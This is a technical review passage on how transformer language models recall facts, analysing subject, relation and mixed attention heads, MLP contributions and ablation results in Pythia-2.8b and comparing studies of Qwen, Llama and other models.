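| The Colosseum | – | fight | Italy, Rome |

L22H17 and L21H9 are subject heads for sports, and L17H2 is one for countries. Each has a speciality that matches neither $S$ nor $R$ exactly. L22H17 is largely confined to basketball. L17H2 writes countries, nationalities and cities together, which helps explain why Paris and Rome rank so high when the correct answer is a country. L21H9 outputs "fight" for the Colosseum, and across 10,000 CounterFact prompts its strongest outputs also included words for wrestling, beer and guns.

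Some outputs are wrong. L16H12, another subject head for countries, puts "Swedish" ahead of "Danish" for the physicist Niels Bohr. L17H17 gives "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, presumably because Jordan is also a country. The model can still answer correctly when one head makes such an error, as long as other components promote the right answer more strongly.

Google DeepMind's study of 1,500 athletes, which used different prompts on the same model, supports this description of L22H17. It found that the head was consistently important only for basketball players and some baseball players. L19H24 was consistently important only for baseball players.

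But the same study shows that some of these heads depend on others. L21H9 gets much of its information from the output of L16H20, a head five layers earlier. L16H20 writes the sport directly at the final token and also at the last token of the athlete's name, where L21H9 and several other important heads read it. Direct logit attribution counts L16H20 and L21H9 as two contributions to "basketball", although an error in L16H20 would probably affect both.

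### How far the relation controls what heads read from the subject

Geva and colleagues had described the final token as using the relation to query the subject for one attribute. In Pythia-2.8b, such a query could raise the attention of heads that write the requested kind of attribute and lower that of the others. To look for this, Chughtai and colleagues kept Michael Jordan as the subject and changed the relation, asking about his sport, country, language and so on.

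L17H2 behaved as the query account predicts, attending more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city. Some subject heads attended strongly to the subject whatever the question, and others varied in their attention with no pattern the researchers could interpret. In the examples they studied, the researchers found only a handful of cases like L17H2, all related to countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant.

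Newer models may rely on it more. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". At every layer, changing the relation altered which heads read the subject far more than changing the year did. They then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation and removed what those heads read from the subject's last token. This changed the model's top answer on 52–67% of the prompts it had answered correctly, compared with 8–12% when they removed equally large contributions from randomly chosen heads.

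This shows that heads with relation-dependent attention matter in those models, but not how much the dependence itself matters, because the experiment removed everything the heads read from the subject, including what they would have read under any relation. The prompts also differed from those in the Pythia study, as each contained a year and followed five worked examples. The two results are compatible, but the query mechanism may be less rare elsewhere than it seems to be in Pythia-2.8b.

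### Relation heads

Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many members of $R$. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest relation head promotes "territory" most, followed by other general words such as "countries". England is at rank 4, France at 10 and Germany at 15. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the strongest relation head promotes "games" and "roles", with soccer at rank 5, ballet at 16, violin at 27 and basketball at 30. It seems to promote things that a person can play, not only sports.

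These heads are also less specialised than their role in a single prompt suggests. L13H31 is important for both sports and countries, but across the 10,000 CounterFact prompts its strongest outputs were words such as "locations", "places" and "cities". Chughtai and colleagues speculate that it promotes sports because place names often start with a sport, as in "basketball stadium".

Unlike subject heads, relation heads could in principle adapt to the other part of the prompt. The word "sport" comes after "Michael Jordan", so its vector may already contain information about him by the time the head reads it. But in Pythia-2.8b, the relation heads' preferences among sports, countries and cities barely changed with the subject. The small differences may partly come from the normalisation, since $\sigma$ varies from prompt to prompt.

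A stable output could still have indirect effects through later components. To test for these, Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the top five relation heads on a prompt about one subject and inserted them into a prompt with the same relation but a different subject. If the heads carried subject-specific information, the swap should have made the model worse at giving the right answer.

For sports, performance did not fall on average, measured by either the log probability of the answer or its logit relative to the other subject's answer. For countries, the average log probability did not fall either, but the logit difference decreased slightly. The swap tended to help when the answer already had a low probability. The researchers suspect that the heads also carry some general signal of the model's confidence.

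The small drop for countries means that these heads may depend somewhat on the subject, and an average can hide individual prompts on which the swap did harm. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the model needs these heads, since the replacements promoted countries or sports just as the originals had. Independence from the subject may also be partly due to this model's size, since some relation heads in the larger Pythia-6.9b favour the right answer.

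### MLPs at the final token

The early MLPs enrich the subject at its last token. Chughtai and colleagues added up the outputs of all MLP layers at the prompt's final token. The sum promoted many members of $R$, but it usually raised the right answer less than other members.

For the country of the Eiffel Tower, its three highest tokens were "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia". France was not in the top 50. For the capital of England, the top two were Budapest and Oslo, and London was not in the top 50 either. Its highest tokens, like those of the relation heads, hardly changed with the subject.

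The MLPs raise the logit of the right answer, France, relative to the average token, but lower it relative to Niger. Chughtai and colleagues measure against the average token, so they count the MLPs' contribution as positive. The MLPs help by putting countries ahead of other words, but the model needs the attention heads to pick out France.

The researchers did not establish how the MLPs produce this effect. The MLPs may respond to what the relation heads have written, or to information about the relation that reaches the final token by another route. Adding up the MLPs' effects across all layers could also hide individual MLPs that favour the right answer if others oppose it. When the researchers swapped all the MLP outputs at the final token between athletes, performance on sports did not fall on average. But for some other relations, the MLPs had a significant indirect effect that depended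 on the subject, which the researchers did not explain.

Two studies of larger models describe more specifically what late MLPs do. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. Attention mainly moved subject information to the final token, where the MLPs used it to promote the answers. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" in Llama2-7B. The vector at Mozart's name did not distinguish his mother, Maria, from his father, Leopold. The difference between the two parents began to grow later, at the relation and the final token. Yu and colleagues attribute this to deeper attention heads and MLPs that combine Mozart's features with the relation.

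The tasks may explain part of the contrast with Pythia-2.8b. Promoting every country helps a model reach "France" because there are only about 200 countries, but promoting every song title would do little to help it find one by a particular artist. Chughtai and colleagues' handwritten prompts mostly ask for answers from small categories, where components that use only the relation can contribute most.

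### Mixed heads

A mixed head reads both the subject and the relation and writes the sum of what it gets from each. L22H15, which specialises in sports and communication, is a mixed head for "plays the sport of". After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it contributes the following amounts to the logits:

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
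| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

(The figure of about 0.27 comes from subtracting the relation's contribution from the total. The contributions don't add up exactly because the head also reads a little from the rest of the prompt.)

The relation's tokens alone put "games" ahead of "basketball" by 0.056. The subject favours "basketball" by more than that, so "basketball" leads by 0.073 in the total. Splitting the head's contribution by source token shows that the larger part comes from the relation's tokens, while the part from the subject determines which word ranks higher. Without the split, the head would appear to retrieve "basketball" in a single step.

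But the relation's tokens do more here than promote sports in general, which would not explain why basketball leads the other sports. With the baseball player Mike Trout as the subject, L22H15 reads 0.610 for "games" and 0.603 for "baseball" from the relation. With the American football player Tom Brady, "football" comes first at 0.561. The top-scoring sport changes with the athlete, so information about the athlete must have reached the relation's tokens before L22H15 read them.

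Chughtai and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the subject from all the relation's tokens except the last. They then ranked the right answer in what each mixed head read from the relation. For L22H15, football fell from rank 0 to 9 with Brady and baseball from 1 to 3 with Trout, but basketball rose from 1 to 0 with Jordan. For L21H23 on the Colosseum prompt, Italy fell from 0 to 77.

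Across all 18 combinations of head and prompt, the right answer fell by 167 places on average, which the researchers take as a sign of significant movement of information from the subject to the relation. That average is misleading because the answer fell 2,860 places in a single case, while the median fall was 2. The answer moved down in 11 cases, didn't move in 4 and moved up in 3. The test also didn't stop information from moving from the subject to the final "of", which is part of the relation. The test supports the claim that information leaks between the two parts of the prompt, but it gives little idea of how much.

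Some mixed heads don't come close to giving the answer. L17H30 specialises in players and things to play. For Michael Jordan, it promotes "players" most, with a total of 1.716, while "basketball" gets 0.782 and ranks 34th. L18H25 seems to specialise in transport and consumer goods, and its highest tokens from Tom Brady's name are "Formula" and "luggage". It probably contributes to sports because words such as "golf" (also a car model) and "track" have meanings in both areas.

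Chughtai and colleagues concede that the boundary around mixed heads is fuzzy. They class L26H8 as mixed, but its behavior varies between prompts. On the Colosseum prompt, it gets 0.963 for Italy from the subject and 0.109 from the relation, a ratio of about 9. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, it gets 1.815 for France from the subject and 0.086 from the relation, a ratio of about 21, which would make it a subject head if every prompt gave a similar ratio. For the Taj Mahal, it weakly promotes Paris and barely responds to India. The dataset contains only seven subjects for this relation, so a different choice of landmarks might have changed the label.

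## How the contributions sum, and what is lost when one is cut

Whichever label fits a head like L26H8, its output goes into the same sum as those of the other heads and the MLPs. That alone says little about factual recall, because the final logits of any transformer with a single residual stream are a sum over its components, once $\sigma$ is fixed. Chughtai and colleagues have something narrower in mind when they call a mechanism additive. They set three conditions:

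1. Several components independently and directly raise the logit of the right answer, relative to the average token.
2. These components differ in kind, meaning that they promote meaningfully different tokens.
3. Their contributions reinforce each other on the right answer, even if some of the components promote another token more.

The second condition excludes a model that only becomes more confident by adding up copies of the same component. The condition has no numerical threshold, so applying it requires judgement. In Pythia-2.8b, the four kinds of component produce only two kinds of output: possible answers to the question and attributes of the subject.

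Some components succeed alone, which the third condition allows. For example, L23H22, a mixed head that specialises in countries and languages, promotes Italy more than any other token after the Colosseum prompt.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that must classify whole numbers as divisible by 6 or not. A non-additive model could memorise the multiples of 6. An additive one could have a circuit that adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, and another that adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. A constant bias of −1.5 completes the model. (The paper describes this as a −1.5 logit for "false", but the example only works if the bias counts against "true".)

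| Number | From the test for 2 | From the test for 3 | Bias | Total for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Only 12 gets a positive total, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6. If we removed either circuit, the total for 12 would fall to −0.5 and the model would misclassify it.

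### A score with two parts

Factual recall works in a similar way if components that read the subject promote everything in $S$, the subject's attributes, and components that read the relation promote everything in $R$, the possible answers to the question. In the simplest version, each candidate $a$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(a) = s\,[a \in S] + r\,[a \in R]$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Here $s$ and $r$ are positive amounts added to a logit, not the subject and relation themselves. After the Colosseum prompt, Italy gets $s + r$, Albania gets $r$ and Rome gets $s$. Italy therefore beats Albania by $s$ and Rome by $r$, and no single component has to work out that Italy is the answer.

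The formula fails when a wrong attribute is in both sets. Michael Jordan briefly played professional baseball, so baseball would tie with basketball after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". This may be happening when Pythia-2.8b completes "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", where it ranks Manchester first and Cambridge second. Turing had studied at Cambridge and held a fellowship there. But being in both sets doesn't guarantee a high rank. Stephen Hawking was an undergraduate at Oxford, yet when the prompt is about him, Oxford ranks behind Edinburgh and Manchester, neither of which he attended.

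The formula is too simple because it promotes all members of a set equally. If we let the two amounts depend on the candidate, the right answer $a^*$ beats a competitor $b$ when

$$s(a^*) - s(b) > r(b) - r(a^*)$$

The subject must boost the right answer over the competitor by more than the relation boosts the competitor over the right answer. In Pythia-2.8b, for instance, the MLPs boost Niger over France, so the attention heads must boost France over Niger by a larger margin. The same inequality means the model can rank Manchester above Cambridge if it associates Turing more strongly with Manchester.

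### How much each kind of component contributes

Chughtai and colleagues added up the direct logit attributions to the right answer over their whole dataset, again relative to the average token. Subject heads supplied 18% of the final logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%.

They left out several components that lower the right answer's logit. The four shares add up to 99%, so they are presumably shares of what the included components add, before any suppression. Shares of the final logit could be considerably different. If the included components add 10 to a logit and the suppressing ones subtract 2, then MLPs that add 3 supply 30% of what the included components add but 37.5% of the final logit.

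Subject heads supplied the smallest share of the logit, but they were the most common of the three types among the ten heads with the largest attribution on each prompt. Of these top heads, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. The mix varied by relation. For "plays the sport of", the top ten contained two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads. For "is in the country of", it contained four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads.

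Relation heads and MLPs together supply 54% of Italy's logit, but they also add most of that amount to the logits of other countries. These figures therefore don't measure how much a component helps the model choose Italy over Albania.

### Cutting one direct path

The shares describe normal runs, so Chughtai and colleagues also measured how much worse the model does without each kind of component. They removed only the components' direct contribution to the logits, and every later component still received the original output. They did it this way because later layers can compensate for a full deletion and hide its effect. The results therefore measure only direct effects, and a full deletion could do more or less damage.

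The loss measures the damage from a cut. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, averaged over the prompts for one relation. Chughtai and colleagues report the starting loss and the percentage increase after each cut for eight of their ten relations. The percentages are hard to compare because the starting losses differ. For example, cutting the relation heads raises the loss by 710% for a landmark's country and 206% for a country's capital, but the resulting losses are similar (4.13 and 4.32). The table below therefore converts the percentages into losses.

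| Relation | Nothing cut | Subject heads cut | Relation heads cut | Mixed heads cut | MLPs cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | 0.79 | 2.41 | 3.03 | 3.97 |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | 1.79 | 4.13 | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | 2.36 | 4.32 | 2.69 | 4.55 |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | 4.27 | 3.12 | 4.52 | 3.24 |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | 1.41 | 3.74 | 1.11 | 5.05 |
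| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | 4.65 | 1.77 | 2.71 | 4.63 |
| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | 1.59 | 5.09 | 1.84 | 2.62 |
| is from the country of | 1.16 | 3.44 | 3.88 | 2.34 | 4.13 |

If the loss is averaged over the prompts, $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the right answer. For "is in the country of", cutting the relation heads lowers this mean from 60% to 1.6%. For "plays the sport of", cutting the subject heads lowers it only from 51% to 45%.

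Every cut increased the loss, but the most damaging cut depended on the relation. Cutting the MLPs did the most damage for four relations, cutting the relation heads for two, cutting the mixed heads for leagues, and cutting the subject heads, by a tiny margin, for macronutrients. The ranking can differ even when two prompts ask for the same kind of answer. Of the four cuts, the MLP cut did the least damage when the prompt asked for a landmark's country and the most when it asked for a person's country.

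Part of this variation comes from the labels. Chughtai and colleagues classify heads separately for each relation, so "subject heads cut" removes a different set of heads in each row. For sports, most of the important heads are mixed, and they still contribute information from the athlete's name after the subject heads are cut, so the small rise from 0.68 to 0.79 doesn't mean that the name hardly matters. Similarly, cutting the relation heads may do little damage for macronutrients because the MLPs still promote words such as "protein" and "fat".

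How a model distributes a relation across its heads may also depend on the relation. Popovič and Färber found that, in larger models, the range of a relation's possible answers predicts how concentrated its features are in individual attention heads. They tested classifiers rather than ablations, so their result doesn't directly explain the losses in Pythia-2.8b.

Chughtai and colleagues don't say whether they replaced the missing contribution with zero or an average. An average over prompts with the same relation would have preserved most of what the relation heads write, so the large losses in that column suggest they used something else.

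### When the answer keeps first place

The damage from a cut also depends on how far the answer led and which competitors it led. Suppose $s = 4$ and $r = 6$ in the simple formula, so that Italy has 10, Albania 6 and Rome 4. Halving the relation's contribution leaves Italy with 7, Rome with 4 and Albania with 3. Italy's lead shrinks from 4 to 3, and Rome replaces Albania as the closest competitor. Halving the subject's contribution instead leaves Italy with 8 and Albania with 6. Italy loses its lead only if we remove one of the contributions completely. It then ties with every other country if we removed the subject's contribution, or with Rome if we removed the relation's.

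A cut can change the model's top answer when the runner-up is close. If Cambridge trails Manchester by half a logit, a cut that lowers Manchester by one logit more than Cambridge puts Cambridge ahead. The same relative drop would still leave Italy in first place by 3 logits.

We can't determine which of these happened from the losses in the table, because loss depends only on the right answer's probability, not on how the rest is divided among other tokens. An answer with 45% ranks first if the other 55% is spread over many tokens, but second if one competitor has 50%. Even an answer with 1.6% could rank first in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, as long as no other token has more.

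Averaging the loss also hides differences between prompts. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on one prompt and 22.5% on another, the average loss is the same as if it gave 45% on both. Yet the model clearly answers the first prompt correctly and may well get the second wrong. With so few subjects for each relation, a few badly affected prompts can account for much of a rise in average loss. One would need the rank of the right answer on each prompt to find out whether a cut makes the model answer "Albania".

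### Why a network might learn a sum

Chughtai and colleagues conjecture that models recall facts by adding up imprecise contributions because this is easier to learn. Several simple circuits working in parallel may be easier to learn than one precise circuit with many steps, each of which depends on the output of the one before. Earlier studies of toy models also found this kind of parallel solution.

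They add that, because of the softmax, promoting wrong answers does little harm as long as the right one ends up well ahead. Suppose a model is choosing among 200 countries, the right answer is Italy, and the 199 wrong ones have equal logits. If Italy leads them by 5 logits, it gets only 43% of the probability. If it leads by 10, it gets 99%, even if every country has a high logit compared with other words. So a model can tolerate relation heads that promote every country if the subject's contribution is large enough.

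This is plausible, but the ablations don't test it. Theoretical work provides a different kind of evidence by proving which solutions small transformers can implement and, in some cases, which ones they learn in training.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that summing is sufficient for factual recall in a simplified task. Each prompt contains a subject token and a relation token among random filler tokens. No two relations share an answer, so no capital city, for example, is also a president. In their network, which has one attention layer and no MLP, heads that attend to the subject write the sum of all the subject's answers, and heads that attend to the relation write the sum of all the relation's answers. Only the right answer is in both sums. This is the score formula with $s$ equal to $r$, and ties cannot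 occur because the subject's other answers all belong to other relations.

The construction uses random vectors for the tokens. These overlap slightly, so they need enough dimensions to keep the summed answers distinguishable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of dimensions must be at least the number of relations and at least the number of answers to any one relation.

Nichani and colleagues also proved that a different solution works, in which attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector and an MLP maps each pair to its answer. The MLP then needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts. The attention-only solution can work with about as few parameters, so storage capacity alone does little to favor it. In their experiments, trained models could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention parameters, or for fewer attention parameters with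 a larger MLP, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens.

Another of their theorems shows that a simplified attention model, trained on many more subjects than relations, first learns to use only the relation. At this stage, if asked for the capital of France, it gives a random capital. In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss levelled off at $\log 8$, which is the loss from guessing among the eight answers for the right relation. It then fell to zero as the model learned to use the subject. The model probably learns to use the relation first because each relation appears in far more training examples than each subject does.

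### A subject head that suppresses

In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) construct a one-layer attention-only model in which the subject head works the other way round. The relation head adds all attributes of the requested type, as before. The subject head subtracts every attribute that does not belong to the subject. Writing $e_u$ for the output direction of attribute $u$, their sum is

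$$\sum_{u \in R} e_u \; - \sum_{u \notin S} e_u$$

The right answer gets 1 from the relation head and loses nothing, so it ends at 1. Any other attribute of the requested type gets 1 and loses 1, so it ends at 0. The subject's other attributes stay at 0, and all remaining attributes end at −1. If we add 1 to every attribute's score, we recover the score formula with $s = r = 1$.

This subject head would still appear to promote Italy under direct logit attribution relative to the average token, because it lowers the logits of so many other tokens. A positive contribution in Pythia-2.8b can therefore mean that a component raises the logit of the right answer, lowers the logits of its competitors, or both.

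The proof that this model always answers correctly relies on strong assumptions. Each token has its own dimension, a dedicated token marks the relation, and each of the two heads puts almost all its attention on one token. A third head handles the other words in the text. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that training will find them.

Vasudeva and colleagues trained a model with three heads on 256 subjects and 8 types of attribute. One head attended to the subject and another to the relation, and their outputs closely matched the construction. But with a different random initialisation, the model could learn a subject head that promotes the subject's attributes, as in the construction by Nichani and colleagues. With 2,048 subjects, the model still recalled the facts perfectly, but its heads no longer resembled the construction. So even this tiny architecture can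 recall facts perfectly through different mechanisms.

A further experiment suggests one advantage of keeping the two parts separate. Vasudeva and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where it must infer from the examples that the next word should be a country. The relation head has to attend to the earlier answers instead of a relation token. After fine-tuning on half of the subjects, the model did this and also answered correctly for the other half. In their analysis, fine-tuning only has to give the model a new way to identify the relation, and the part of the subject head that links subjects to attributes can stay the same.

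### Selecting one answer instead

Sums of this kind depend on different relations having different sets of possible answers. Suppose that Ann's mother is Eve and her teacher is Joan, while Bob's mother is Joan and his teacher is Eve. When the question changes from mother to teacher, the scores must shift toward Joan for Ann and toward Eve for Bob. A component that depends only on the relation produces the same shift for both people, and one that depends only on the subject produces no shift, so no choice of $s(a)$ and $r(a)$ can get all four answers right.

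Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, study this harder case, in which all relations draw on the same pool of answers. In their construction, the subject's embedding consists of one block for each relation, and each block holds the code for one answer, made up of entries of +1 and −1. Attention adds the relation's number, $j$, to this vector. An MLP then erases every block except the $j$-th. For an entry $v$ in block $\ell$, it computes

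$$\max(0,\; v - 2|\ell - j|) \;-\; \max(0,\; -v - 2|\ell - j|)$$

In the requested block, $\ell = j$ and the result is $v$. In any other block, the MLP subtracts at least 2 from a number no greater than 1, so both terms are zero. The MLP stores no facts and works for any subject whose embedding has this form.

Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version without an MLP, with one attention head for each relation. Each head attends to the subject only when the prompt is about its relation, and then copies only the matching block. This is close to the account by Geva and colleagues, in which the relation determines what the final token extracts. L17H2 in Pythia-2.8b behaves a little like one of these relation heads, because it attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or city.

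Both versions require learnable embeddings whose size grows with the number of relations but only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the MLP version needs 1,153 dimensions, far more than the 128 with which trained one-layer models memorised all the facts.

These models also learned to select the answer from the subject's embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues replaced all the facts with new random ones, computed subject embeddings that encoded the new answers, and kept the rest of each model frozen. The models answered many questions about the new facts without further training, which they could not have done if the MLP had stored the old facts.

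The same paper shows that the task is much easier when each answer belongs to only one subject and one relation. The answer's vector can then consist of a subject half and a relation half, so adding the subject's vector to the relation's vector produces it exactly, and no MLP has to select anything. But this does not cover facts like the Colosseum's country, since many other landmarks are also in Italy.

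When the embeddings are too small, the selecting models tend to answer a different question about the same subject. With 48 dimensions, a model answered 59% of questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were of this kind. In Pythia-2.8b, the highest-ranked wrong answers usually fit the question but belong to another subject, as Albania does. That looks more like a sum with a strong contribution from the relation. The comparison is only suggestive, because every answer in the synthetic task fits every question, so the relation alone cannot rule out any answer.

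Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for their structure in five pretrained models, including Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Simple linear classifiers could often read a subject's attributes from the vector at its last token, and worked best in the middle and later layers. This is consistent with the model adding many attributes to the subject's representation before using any one of them. It doesn't show whether later components select one attribute, or whether they promote several and the relation's contribution determines the answer, because either method could start from the same vector.

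## Whether other models divide the work the same way

Chughtai and colleagues repeated part of their Pythia-2.8b analysis on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, using the prompts about athletes' sports and landmarks' countries. They again split the contributions of the most important heads by source token, and found subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads for both relations in all three models.

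Geva and colleagues studied two of these models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and described the relation as part of a query that extracts one attribute from the subject. Those models also have relation heads, so the two accounts don't differ just because they describe different models. A more likely reason is that Geva and colleagues counted only correct answers that ranked first, which misses heads that promote many countries at once.

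The check on other models is much narrower than the original study. It covers two relations with small sets of common answers, and it measures only the heads' direct contributions. The losses after removing each kind of component come only from Pythia-2.8b.

### A relation head that favours the right sport

In Pythia-2.8b, the relation heads promoted much the same sports regardless of the athlete. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues frequently saw relation heads favour the right answer while attending only to the relation. For example, head L26H6 can promote basketball when the prompt is about Michael Jordan and soccer when it is about David Beckham.

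This is possible because the word "sport" comes after the athlete's name. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a subject head first works at "sport" instead of at the end of the prompt, and copies facts about the athlete, including his sport, from his name into the vector at "sport". L26H6 later reads that vector from the final token. It picks up many sports because of the word itself, and the athlete's sport more strongly because the earlier head has already copied it there.

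They tested this with attention knockout, setting all attention from the relation's tokens to the subject to zero. L26H6 then promoted the same set of sports for every player and no longer favoured the right one. So promoting the right sport more strongly depended on information that attention had carried from the name to the relation. But the knockout blocked this attention in every head at once, so it doesn't show which head carried the information.

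The mixed heads in Pythia-2.8b also seemed to pick up some information that had leaked into the relation's tokens, though blocking the leak usually changed the right answer's rank by only a few places. L26H6 is a clearer case. The ratio $\rho$ classifies a head only by the position it reads from, which is a weakness, because L26H6 counts as a relation head even though its output depends on the athlete. Its contribution is still added to the sum, but the relation's part of the score now depends partly on the subject. Cutting the subject heads' direct paths would leave some support for basketball in particular, but hiding the athlete's name from the relation's tokens would remove it.

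Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms they found may not occur in models of all sizes, and they expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits. Their evidence for a trend is weak because it comes from comparing two models in one family.

### Early attention in Qwen

Those replications concern how heads at the final token use facts about the subject. In a broader comparison, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied which components load those facts into the subject's vector. They tested 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The models came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, and from a set of Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had further trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. They tested each model on 100 CounterFact statements that it completed correctly.

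In causal tracing at the subject's last token, restoring early MLPs recovered much of the answer's probability in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, consistent with what Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on Qwen, restoring early attention layers was also notably effective, and this effect was heavily concentrated in the fourth layer.

Choe and colleagues call their second test severing. Meng and colleagues had used the same test to show that GPT-2 XL depends on its middle MLPs. The experimenters restore a vector at the subject's last token but keep the attention or MLP output there as it was in the noised run. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated. The table gives the share of the restoration effect that disappeared, to the nearest per cent.

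| Model | MLPs severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek model based on Qwen (1.5B) | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, Qwen looks almost the same as Llama, and its early attention hardly matters. The third test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues took the normal prompt, without noise, and set the attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Geva and colleagues required exact matches with words from Wikipedia, but Choe and colleagues also accepted near-synonyms, using a second model to score similarity in meaning. With their threshold of 0.7, "fight" matches "combat", but "cinema" scores slightly too low to match "movie".

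Removing early MLPs sharply reduced the number of related tokens in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek version, removing early attention layers also caused a large drop.

Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the many routes that information can take through attention. If one attention layer is blocked, information can still reach the same position through another, whereas an MLP works on one position and has no alternative route. The design of the severing test suggests another reason. The test restores only the subject's last token, so the earlier tokens of the name remain noisy. An attention layer that reads those tokens would produce a corrupted output anyway, so replacing that output with the one from the noised run changes little. An MLP reads only the restored vector, so severing it removes a computation that would otherwise have worked. In the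 knockout test, all the tokens are intact, so blocking attention removes information that it would normally bring.

The knockout is therefore the better test of early attention, but it doesn't confirm Choe and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen stores facts there. Early attention may only combine the parts of a name so that MLPs can look up the facts, as in Pythia-2.8b. Choe and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. When they repeated causal tracing on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which have no parts to combine, Qwen's early attention still stood out. The effect also grew at the token just after the subject in every model they tried.

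Model family doesn't fully predict the pattern. Early attention contributed significantly in GPT-2 Large, and in Llama-3.2-3B the knockout results pointed to early attention instead of early MLPs. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled the Qwen or Llama models they came from, but the 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues examined MLP size, number of heads, attention type, tokenizer and vocabulary size as possible causes, but none consistently separated the two patterns.

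All of this is consistent with the additive account of the final token. Attention heads at that token could read a subject's attributes and add them to the relation's contribution whether MLPs or attention had supplied those attributes.

### When one head is enough to break recall

Qwen also stands out when researchers remove heads from the whole network. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) wrote 493 factual prompts with single-token answers and kept, for each model, those it could answer. Venkatesh then removed heads one at a time, most important first, until the model had lost 80% of its accuracy. The table shows how many heads this took, both on the facts each model could answer and on those that all three models in its family could answer.

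| Model | Own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M has only 144 heads, so Venkatesh had to remove nearly all of them. The results for Pythia-6.9B show how much the choice of facts matters: four heads were enough on its own set, but it took 93 on the easier shared set. (For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, the paper gives both one head and eight.)

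Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads in each layer but only two such sets, so disabling one set affects six heads. Pythia's heads don't share keys or values, so disabling one head is a much smaller intervention. The two families also differ in their training data and methods, and Venkatesh gave Pythia sentences to complete but Qwen questions to answer. Llama also uses grouped-query attention, yet Choe and colleagues found that several Llama models relied on early MLPs, as GPT-2 XL did. That study measured something else, but its findings make it less likely that grouped-query attention explains everything unusual about Qwen.

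The critical head in the two larger Qwen models is in the first layer, where it reads token embeddings that no earlier component has enriched. Removing all the heads in that layer cut accuracy by 97.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. The most important head for choosing the right one of two names in a sentence, a task that requires no stored facts, was also in the first layer. These heads seem more likely to do general work that later layers depend on than to retrieve capitals or sports. Such a head has a large total effect on the answer but may have almost no direct effect, so the result is compatible with many later heads adding to the answer in parallel.

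### Reading the relation from single heads

The additive account also requires heads to move relation information to the final token. Popovič and Färber looked for this information in three Llama models and Qwen3-4B by training linear classifiers on the heads' outputs at that token.

Each prompt showed the model a sentence with two names blanked out for it to fill in. For example, a sentence about the actor Jackie Shroff indicated that he was the father of someone whose name was missing by calling his wife the "mother of" that person. Popovič and Färber recorded the output of each head just before the model produced the second name, and the classifier had to identify the relation from it, here "child". Showing the whole sentence first matters because the words that express the relation may come after the missing name, where the model could not otherwise read them.

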